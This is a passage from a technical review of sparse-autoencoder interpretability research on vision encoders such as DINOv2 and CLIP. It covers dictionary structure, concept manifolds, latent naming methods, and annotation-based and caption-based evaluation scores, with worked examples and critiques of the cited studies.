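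Even a stable atom can give a misleading impression of the encoder. Almost all the energy belonged to latents that were active only for images or only for captions, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. But many of the atoms pointed in directions that barely distinguished images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's selection step. Suppose a "dog" latent scores 0.50 for dog photographs and 0.45 for captions about dogs, and needs 0.48 for the SAE to keep it. It will then be active only for the photographs, even though the model represents dogs almost equally in both.

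### Structure in the DINOv2 dictionary

The linear representation hypothesis requires atoms that are nearly perpendicular and only occasionally active. But Fel and colleagues found that in DINOv2, the atoms, which started as a random dictionary, became more similar to one another and less perpendicular during training. A non-negligible fraction formed tight groups. The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were, especially for segmentation and depth estimation.

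Some of this similarity may come from the archetypal constraint, since RA-SAE had a higher maximum cosine than TopK in the comparison of methods. Fel and colleagues offer another explanation that involves the method, which is that an SAE lowers its error most by placing many atoms in the directions where activations vary most. Even so, every unconstrained SAE had at least one pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.56 or more, so these SAEs also failed the strict requirement that every pair be nearly perpendicular.

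Fel and colleagues also found pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions, such as atoms for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to cover both ends of one axis. If white shirts have the activation (2, 0) and black shirts (−2, 0), the SAE needs both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while PCA would need only one direction. The encoder may therefore have one signed feature where the dictionary has two atoms. A search for related atoms by high cosine similarity would miss these pairs, because their cosine is close to −1.

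The correlation between how often atoms are active together and how similar their directions are was only 0.28. Any dictionary that reconstructs activations well should show some positive correlation. The position latents that are always active also depart from the hypothesis.

Fel and colleagues then studied the tokens of single images without using a dictionary. A few principal components explained most of the variation among an image's tokens, and the resulting colour maps changed smoothly across objects. To test whether position caused this smoothness, they trained linear decoders to predict each token's location. The decoders could recover the exact location up to layer 8, but by the final layers the positional information had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet. Position corresponded mainly to the third to fifth principal components. Removing the positional directions left the maps smooth.

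The smoothness therefore reflects more than each patch's position, but it is weak evidence against sparse directions. Neighbouring patches usually look alike, and attention mixes their tokens, so even the coefficient of a sparse "fur" direction could change gradually across a rabbit. Removing linearly decodable position may also leave some positional information behind.

### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose that features may be regions between landmark points instead of directions. They call these points archetypes and group them into sets called tiles. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, an activation is

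$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

Here aⱼ is an archetype, Tᵢ is a tile, and S is the small set of tiles active for the token. Within each active tile, the coefficients form a weighted average, and the activation is the sum of these averages. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of two shapes, which contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.

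Suppose one tile contains "rabbit" (4, 0) and "cat" (0, 4), and another contains "near" (1, 1) and "far" (−1, −1). A nearby animal that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat has the activation (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2). The coefficient of "rabbit" can't exceed 1 here, whereas it could keep growing under the linear hypothesis. Pushing an activation beyond the rabbit archetype would therefore take it outside the range that the encoder produces. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why stronger interventions sometimes stop working or have the opposite effect.

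The main theoretical support comes from self-attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a value vector for every token. A head's output is a weighted average of these vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. For a given image, the output of the attention step therefore has exactly the form the hypothesis describes.

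It is much less certain that this extends to the whole encoder. The value vectors come from the image's own tokens, so they change from one image to the next, whereas the archetypes are supposed to be landmarks shared across images. The layer also adds the attention output to each token's existing vector and then applies a nonlinear network. These operations need not preserve the structure.

Fel and colleagues describe their three experimental results as preliminary:

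- Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The second half of this result is almost guaranteed, because those paths pass through real tokens. The first half is awkward for the hypothesis, since a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points. It fits only if different tokens use different tiles, or if real activations fill the shape unevenly.
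- Ten archetypes per image rebuilt the image's tokens more accurately than an SAE. But this method fits new archetypes to every image, whereas the SAE has to use one dictionary for all of them. It also tests only the case of a single tile.
- After clustering, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together. Other kinds of structure could produce such groups too.

A proper test would fit several tiles at once, with archetypes shared across images, and compare the result with an SAE on new images. But even a good fit would not identify the tiles. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so the hexagon alone does not show whether it came from two tiles with three archetypes each or from three tiles with two each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. They suggest using attention weights and earlier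 layers to resolve it, because these contain information that the final activations have lost.

### Curved features and the atoms that cover them

A continuous property may follow a curve or surface, called a manifold, in the activation space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how SAEs represent manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Most of their evidence comes from synthetic data and Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, so it applies to vision encoders only by analogy.

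Suppose the direction of the light in a photograph can turn through a full circle, and the encoder represents the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ). With non-negative coefficients, four atoms at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can rebuild every activation exactly, with at most two active at a time. Four atoms at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° do equally well. If two runs produced these dictionaries, each atom would be 45° from its best match and the stability would be 0.71, even though both dictionaries describe the encoder correctly. Bhalla and colleagues argue that some of the instability of SAEs arises this way, which would produce partial matches like the one for "rabbit".

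They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the manifold. In *shattering*, each atom covers a separate piece of it, such as a 10° range of light directions. In *dilution*, many atoms overlap, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold.

Whether an SAE captures, shatters or dilutes a manifold depends partly on its settings. Bhalla and colleagues built 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on sums of points from them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when k, the number of atoms active at a time, was about four. The manifolds shattered when k was lower and became diluted when it was higher. The shapes in the data were the same, so the user's choice of k changed what the dictionary seemed to show.

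In Llama, activations for the days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the loop. None of the five SAE designs captured manifolds like this one compactly. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

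The choice of SAE design also affects which differences between activations a dictionary can easily show. For the days of the week, TopK SAEs separated activations by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty used straight boundaries. They differ because they select atoms by different rules. Without bias terms, a TopK SAE selects the same atoms for (1, 0) and (3, 0), because tripling an activation triples every score and leaves their order unchanged. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can be active for (3, 0) but not (1, 0). TopK therefore suits features that differ in direction, while ReLU can also separate features that differ in strength.

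A sparse method is guaranteed to capture a manifold under certain mathematical conditions, but SAEs for vision encoders don't seem to meet them. For a shape that lies in a plane, the theorem used by Bhalla and colleagues requires every pair of atoms to have a cosine below 1/3. In each of the SAEs on DINOv2, at least one pair had a cosine of 0.56 or higher. These SAEs could still capture the shape, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

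Position in DINOv2 may be a feature that an SAE splits up. In the final layers, position occupies a two-dimensional sheet, but the dictionary has separate latents for left, right and bottom. Someone who read these latents one at a time would see three features, though the encoder may have a single map of the image.

Such latents must be grouped before they can be interpreted. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine latents from three known manifolds in Llama. Patterns of joint activity recovered the groups, but the cosine between atoms did not. They use a model that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart, after accounting for the remaining latents. A strong tendency to be active apart can also indicate that two latents belong together, since latents that cover different parts of one manifold are rarely active at the same time. They regard this grouping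 as a workaround, because latents that respond to several manifolds blur the pattern.

Comparing groups of atoms instead of single atoms would also be a fairer way to compare runs. In the example of the light, the two dictionaries have a stability of 0.71, even though their atoms span the same plane. Comparing the planes would give perfect agreement, while two runs with unrelated features would still disagree.

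## Whether the extracted units match human concepts

Even an accurate and stable dictionary is useful only if people know what its units represent. A wrong name can hide a fault that the inspection should have found, for example if someone names a latent "pneumonia" when it responds to a hospital's watermark.

### How units get names

As with neurons, the most common method is to inspect the images that activate a latent most. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) did this by eye, on the grounds that vision had no equivalent of the automated labelling used for language, where a language model summarises the text that activates a latent. But Chiaburu and colleagues describe two earlier automated methods for naming neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-text model to score a neuron's activations against a list of words that the user supplies. MILAN looks for the description d that has the highest pointwise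 mutual information with the image regions E where a neuron is active:

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "zebra" has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002. "Zebra" scores higher because it is 100 times as likely as usual, while "animal" is only three times as likely. The second term therefore penalises vague descriptions that would fit almost any neuron.

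Newer methods use large multimodal models to describe latents. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) has a model describe each activated image region separately, and a language model then summarises the descriptions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives the encoder an empty image, adds one latent's direction to the encoder's activations, and prompts the multimodal model to describe the image. This tests how the latent affects the model's answer, which may differ from what normally activates the latent. Adding one strong direction to the activations for an empty image may also produce activations unlike any the encoder produces from photographs.

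These methods can produce a name even for a latent with no coherent meaning, so the names need testing.

### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

A latent may be active in one part of an image because of something in another, as the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2 show. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) looks for the cause by applying attribution to a latent's activation instead of a class score. For CLIP, the attribution maps often differed from the activation maps. One latent that seemed to detect an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name.

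In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use "information scope" to mean how much of the image a latent draws on. A "dog" latent, for example, might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to fur. They enlarge a photograph so that it is one patch taller and wider, then cut two crops from opposite corners. For a CLIP model with 14 × 14 patches, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches and a thin strip of their surroundings differ.

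They then compare the latent's activation maps on the shared patches, with each map scaled to add up to 1. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest total distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score averages this distance over the five images that activate the latent most and divides it by the diagonal of the shared grid:

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5 \times 13\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

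The score would be 0 if none of a latent's activation moved, and 4/18.4 ≈ 0.22 if all of it moved by four patches in every image. Most latents in three CLIP models had low scores, but 15% to 32% were above the thresholds of 0.13 to 0.20 that Ro and colleagues chose from the distribution. These high-scoring latents were mainly active on high-norm tokens, which earlier work had linked to global information. In the Base model, their average activation was 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other tokens. The position of such a latent on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of its meaning, since moving the crop by one patch can move the activation elsewhere.

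Ro and colleagues also subtracted each group's contribution from the activations and trained new linear probes:

| CLIP model | Latents removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 74.8% | 25.9 |
| Base | High-scoring | 75.5% | 26.0 |
| Base | Low-scoring | 64.9% | 11.7 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | None | 80.7% | 24.9 |
| Large, 336-pixel images | High-scoring | 82.1% | 24.0 |
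| Large, 336-pixel images | Low-scoring | 82.9% | 15.5 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the low-scoring latents, as expected if they hold local detail. The same pattern appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and a supervised transformer. However, the low-scoring group in the CLIP models is two to six times as large as the high-scoring group, so part of the damage to segmentation may come from removing more latents. Removing random groups of the same sizes would show how much.

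A latent with a low score may also still depend on other patches, because shifting the crop by one patch leaves nearly all of the surroundings in place. An "Elsewhere" latent could stay active on the same background patches in both crops and get a low score, even though a distant rabbit activates it. The score identifies latents whose location is unstable, but finding what activates the rest still requires attribution.

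### Borrowing names from a language model

Researchers have already named hundreds of thousands of SAE latents in language models. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse these names for images with a method called VISTA. In the multimodal models they study, a linear projector converts the vision encoder's tokens into vectors that a language model can process. VISTA keeps the encoder and the language model frozen and trains only the projector. Besides the usual loss for answering questions and captioning images, it minimises

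$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

where eˡ stands for the image tokens at layer l of the language model, SAEₗ(eˡ) is their reconstruction by an SAE trained only on text, and M is the set of chosen layers. The projector therefore learns to produce tokens that the text SAE can rebuild, and a user can look up the active latents in Neuronpedia, a public database of latent descriptions.

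Kravets and colleagues tested the names by using a separate language model to check whether the name of at least one of the three most active latents in a layer described something in the image. With a DINOv2 encoder and a small Gemma language model, the added loss roughly tripled the success rate. They also checked whether the token that most activated an object's latent was inside the object's box. It was in 93% of cases with DINOv2, 70% with I-JEPA (another encoder trained without labels) and 20% with CLIP. The CLIP figure could be close to chance, since randomly chosen tokens would also score 20% if the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average. CLIP's score rose with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's.

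The latents also affect the model's answers. In a photograph of a cat on a couch, replacing the "cat" direction with the "dog" direction on the cat's patches made the model describe a dog. On 100 photographs, an automated judge gave VISTA with DINOv2 an average of 1.46 out of 2 for replacing objects and 1.43 for removing them. The best methods that used SAEs trained on CLIP itself scored 0.99 and 1.06.

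VISTA is more useful for controlling a multimodal model than for inspecting its encoder. The added loss rewards the projector for discarding visual information that the text SAE cannot represent. The projector could discard a texture that DINOv2 encodes but people rarely write about, so inspection would miss it. The names also describe a model with a newly trained projector, so they may not apply to a multimodal model already in use.

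### Splitting, absorption and composition

An SAE's latents can fail to match human concepts in three typical ways. *Feature splitting* divides one concept among several latents, such as one for each breed of dog. In *feature absorption*, a general latent is inactive for some examples of its concept because a more specific latent represents them instead. A "dog" latent might be active for every dog except poodles, which have their own latent. *Feature composition* merges concepts that often occur together, such as a tennis ball and a tennis court, into one latent.

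Sparse training encourages absorption. Suppose every dog contributes (1, 0) to an activation and poodles add (0, 1), so a poodle's activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one atom for "dog" and another for what distinguishes poodles needs two active latents to represent a poodle, with coefficients that add up to 2. With a single atom in the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs one latent with a coefficient of 1.41. Both a limit on active latents and an L1 penalty favour the single atom. Someone who used the "dog" latent to find dogs would then miss the poodles, and couldn't discover this by looking at the images that activate the latent most.

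### Matching groups of latents to annotated attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed a test that accounts for splitting. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "has bill shape: cone", and COCO, which has annotations for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on the class tokens of a Large CLIP model and a Small DINOv2 model, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents.

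The test treats each latent as either on or off for an image and compares it with the annotation. Precision P is the share of images with the latent on that have the attribute, and recall R is the share of images with the attribute that have the latent on. A common way to combine them is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

F₁ weights both equally, and F₀.₅ favours precision. Suppose that images 1 to 4 of eight photographs show dogs:

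| Latent | On for images | Precision | Recall | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 1–7 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| "Poodle" | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| "Terrier" | 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Selecting by F₁ would choose "animal", which already covers every dog, so adding another latent could not help. Klotz and colleagues recommend selecting by F₀.₅, which would choose "poodle". Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, then removes the images that this latent covers and finds the best latent for the rest, which is "terrier". The algorithm counts the group as on if any member is on, so "poodle or terrier" matches the annotation perfectly. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves F₁ or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three latents.

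Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did in every SAE design. But all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the raw activations, so much of the encoder's attribute information did not appear in single latents or small groups.

Part of this gap may come from the matching rule. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly that an SAE represents with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Their algorithm would join these with "or", so the group would also be active for a bird with striped wings. A linear probe can weight the latents so that both must be active. The "or" rule therefore suits concepts that an SAE has split into subtypes, but not those it has split into properties. Many of the bird attributes combine a body part with a colour or pattern, so this could lower their scores considerably.

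The annotations caused problems too. For "upperparts colour: orange", three of the four images with the highest activations showed birds with orange underparts, so the latents matched the colour but not the location. Another bird's annotation omitted its obviously striped breast.

### Testing latents on edited images

A unit can also match a concept because it responds to something that often appears alongside that concept. For "sports ball", one SAE's matched latent was most active on four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, either by changing a single property of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, or by removing one kind of object from a COCO scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs. People reviewed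 all the COCO pairs, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A blind check suggested that about 10% of the unflagged bird edits were faulty.

For each pair, the test records whether the group matched to the added attribute turns on (+1), turns off (−1) or stays the same (0), and does the same for the removed attribute. The TAPAScore is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

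If the "spotted" group turns on in two of four pairs and the "solid" group turns off in three, with no other changes, the score is 0.5 − (−0.75) = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2. The COCO edits only remove objects, so their maximum score is 1.

Groups matched to attributes the edit should not have affected also changed state in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The 21% seems substantial for an edit to one property of a bird, though imperfect edits may account for some of the changes.

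### Controls and the effect of dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues checked whether their own scores and three common ones could distinguish trained SAEs on CLIP from an untrained SAE and from random activations. Their matching scores fell clearly in both controls, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The others did worse:

- The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are. It hardly changed between trained, untrained and random latents.
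- The Feature Monosemanticity Score trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes. It had the same problem on the bird photographs but not on COCO.
- CKNNA measures whether images with similar activations also have similar codes. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The CKNNA result is unsurprising because a random projection into many dimensions roughly preserves distances, so the score is a poor guide to whether people can interpret the latents. The two monosemanticity scores describe individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they were not designed to be averaged over a whole SAE. Even so, a user who reported any of these scores without a control could easily mistake an untrained SAE's result for a success.

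Larger dictionaries contain more latents that match an attribute by chance, so the matching results subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even with this correction, the best size depended on the encoder, the images and the SAE design:

| Encoder and images | Matching as the dictionary grows | Response to edits as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, birds | BatchTopK peaks at 512 and Matryoshka at 256; TopK rises until 2,048 | TopK peaks early and falls sharply; JumpReLU is roughly stable |
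| CLIP, COCO | Rises, then levels off at about 512–1,024 | Falls at large sizes, except for Matryoshka, which peaks at 2,048 |
| DINOv2, birds | BatchTopK and Matryoshka peak early; JumpReLU rises until 4,096 | TopK and JumpReLU fall moderately after 256–512; Matryoshka is best at the largest sizes |
| DINOv2, COCO | Much as for CLIP | Falls only slightly |

The tennis example may explain how matching can improve while the response to edits gets worse. A larger dictionary has room for a latent that represents tennis scenes. This latent matches "sports ball" well in ordinary photographs, but it stays active when an edit removes the ball but keeps the court. Across all the SAEs on CLIP, better matching correlated with a better response to edits for birds. For COCO, the correlation was about zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

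Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but this advice may not apply to dictionaries as large as the 32,000-atom one for DINOv2. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird images less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which is a sign of overfitting. Overfitting cannot explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving. But dictionaries of 256 or 512 latents have fewer latents than the 1,024 dimensions of a Large transformer's class token, so they cannot show whether an SAE recovers more features than there are dimensions.

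### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues avoid a fixed list of attributes by asking whether a verbal description of a latent can predict its activations. They adapted the autointerpretability score, which researchers first developed for language models, in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the encoder's patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a multimodal model caption each square.
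3. Give a language model the captions and the latent's activations for five images that activate it strongly, and ask what the latent detects.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

They tested 27 combinations of three encoders (DINOv2, a supervised transformer and SigLIP), three image collections and three SAE designs. The designs were "vanilla" SAEs with an L1 penalty, TopK SAEs, and matching pursuit SAEs, which choose one atom, subtract its contribution from the activation, and repeat this 100 times. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, and they scored up to 200 per combination, chosen for their high average activation.

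| SAE design | Active latents per token | R² | Autointerpretability score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | About 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but the explanations predicted those activations only moderately at best. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to −0.01 in one test, so the captions did carry useful information.

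The vanilla and TopK results are weak evidence about sparse dictionaries. In the vanilla SAEs, half of all latents were active. That is many times the 384 or 768 numbers in each activation, so accurate reconstruction is no evidence that the atoms are meaningful. A weak L1 penalty is probably one reason so many latents were active. Another is batch normalisation, which centres each latent's score near zero, so about half of the scores remain positive after ReLU.

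The vanilla atoms may not have changed much from their random starting values either. The highest cosine similarity between two atoms was 0.3146 for all three image collections with DINOv2, and 0.2111 for all three with each of the other two encoders. Separately trained dictionaries would be unlikely to match to four decimal places, and these values are close to what 12,288 random directions would give. If the atoms did stay near their starting values, the dictionaries reached an R² of up to 0.99 with nearly random atoms.

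The matching pursuit SAEs are a fairer test. Their scores of 0.28 to 0.43 suggest that words can partly predict many of the most active latents.

A latent's name can be doubtful even when the predicted activations correlate well with the true ones. The language model described one latent as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations. But among the examples it had received, a square of cloudy sky had an activation of 6, the same as a close-up of a leaf. "Background behind the bird" might have been a better name.

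### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures, including R², sparsity and the two scores in the table. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and none of those three included the autointerpretability score or the monosemanticity score. They conclude that no single measure is enough.

That advice is sensible, but some of the disagreement comes from how they calculate the measures. Their monosemanticity score for a latent is

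$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, a_j\, S_{ij}$$

where aᵢ is the latent's activation on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and S is the similarity between two images. Take a latent that is fully active on 10 nearly identical yak photographs out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. The sum is about 90, so its score is 90/999,000 ≈ 0.0001. A latent that is half active on almost every image, with an average similarity of 0.3, scores about 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The measure thus rewards latents for being active often, which could explain why the sparsest SAEs have the lowest scores. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of pairs would give about 1 for the yak latent and 0.3 for the other.

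Another measure, connectivity, is the fraction of latent pairs that are active together in at least one image. It was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so it varies too little to be informative about the other measures.

Evidence that the autointerpretability score agrees with human judgement is limited. Sixteen people described two latents, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on 20 images. Excluding six images on which the latent was inactive, the correlation between the human and automated scores over the remaining 14 was 0.62. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Both latents were easy to name, so the study does not show whether the scores agree for latents that are harder to name.

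The score can be low even when a latent has a clear meaning. Each caption covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels and may leave out the detail that matters. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the captioner or the language model also lower the score. A latent's information scope can lower it too. An "Elsewhere" latent for rabbits is active on grass when there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image. The captions would suggest "grass", and the prediction would fail on grass without a rabbit. Newer multimodal models could take the whole image as input instead of captions, which might reveal the rabbit.

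Comparing SAE latents with the encoder's own neurons shows how much the dictionary adds. On the final layer of DINOv2, a vanilla SAE's latents scored 0.35 and the neurons 0.28. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters also found SAE latents only slightly more interpretable than neurons, though they found both highly interpretable. Those latents came from the language model part of a multimodal model, so the result may not hold for vision encoders. Olson and colleagues are more positive, reporting that SAE latents in vision models are meaningful and seem to reflect how an encoder organises categories.

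### Human concepts as a standard

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people understand, and use annotations instead of asking people directly. The main argument for this standard is practical, because a radiologist who wants to know whether an encoder detects fractures needs a description in terms of fractures, no matter how faithfully some other unit reflects the encoder. Annotations also give researchers a fixed target for running controls and comparing methods.

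The argument against judging SAEs by their agreement with human annotations is that an encoder has no reason to divide images the way people do. Bird annotations separate upperparts from underparts because ornithologists find the distinction useful. An encoder that represents "orange" separately from its location scores lower, even if an SAE has described it correctly. Klotz and colleagues themselves suggest that some unmatched latents may capture low-level or background properties that are important to the encoder. If researchers chose SAEs only by their agreement with annotations, they would favour dictionaries that leave such properties out.

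The standard also affects what a poor score means. Chiaburu and colleagues use a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which each direction matches a concept that people can interpret. Latents that nobody can name would count against this version but not against the version Fel and colleagues use for DINOv2.

People may be able to learn to recognise a latent that has no familiar name. To test this, they could study examples where it is active and then predict its activations on new images. The user study by Chiaburu and colleagues came close to this, although participants also had to write a description. Correct predictions would show that people can recognise the pattern, but showing that a model uses it would require an intervention. For an X-ray encoder, a latent that passed both tests could be worth investigating even if no radiologist had a word for it, because it might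 represent an unknown sign of disease or a fault in the scanner.
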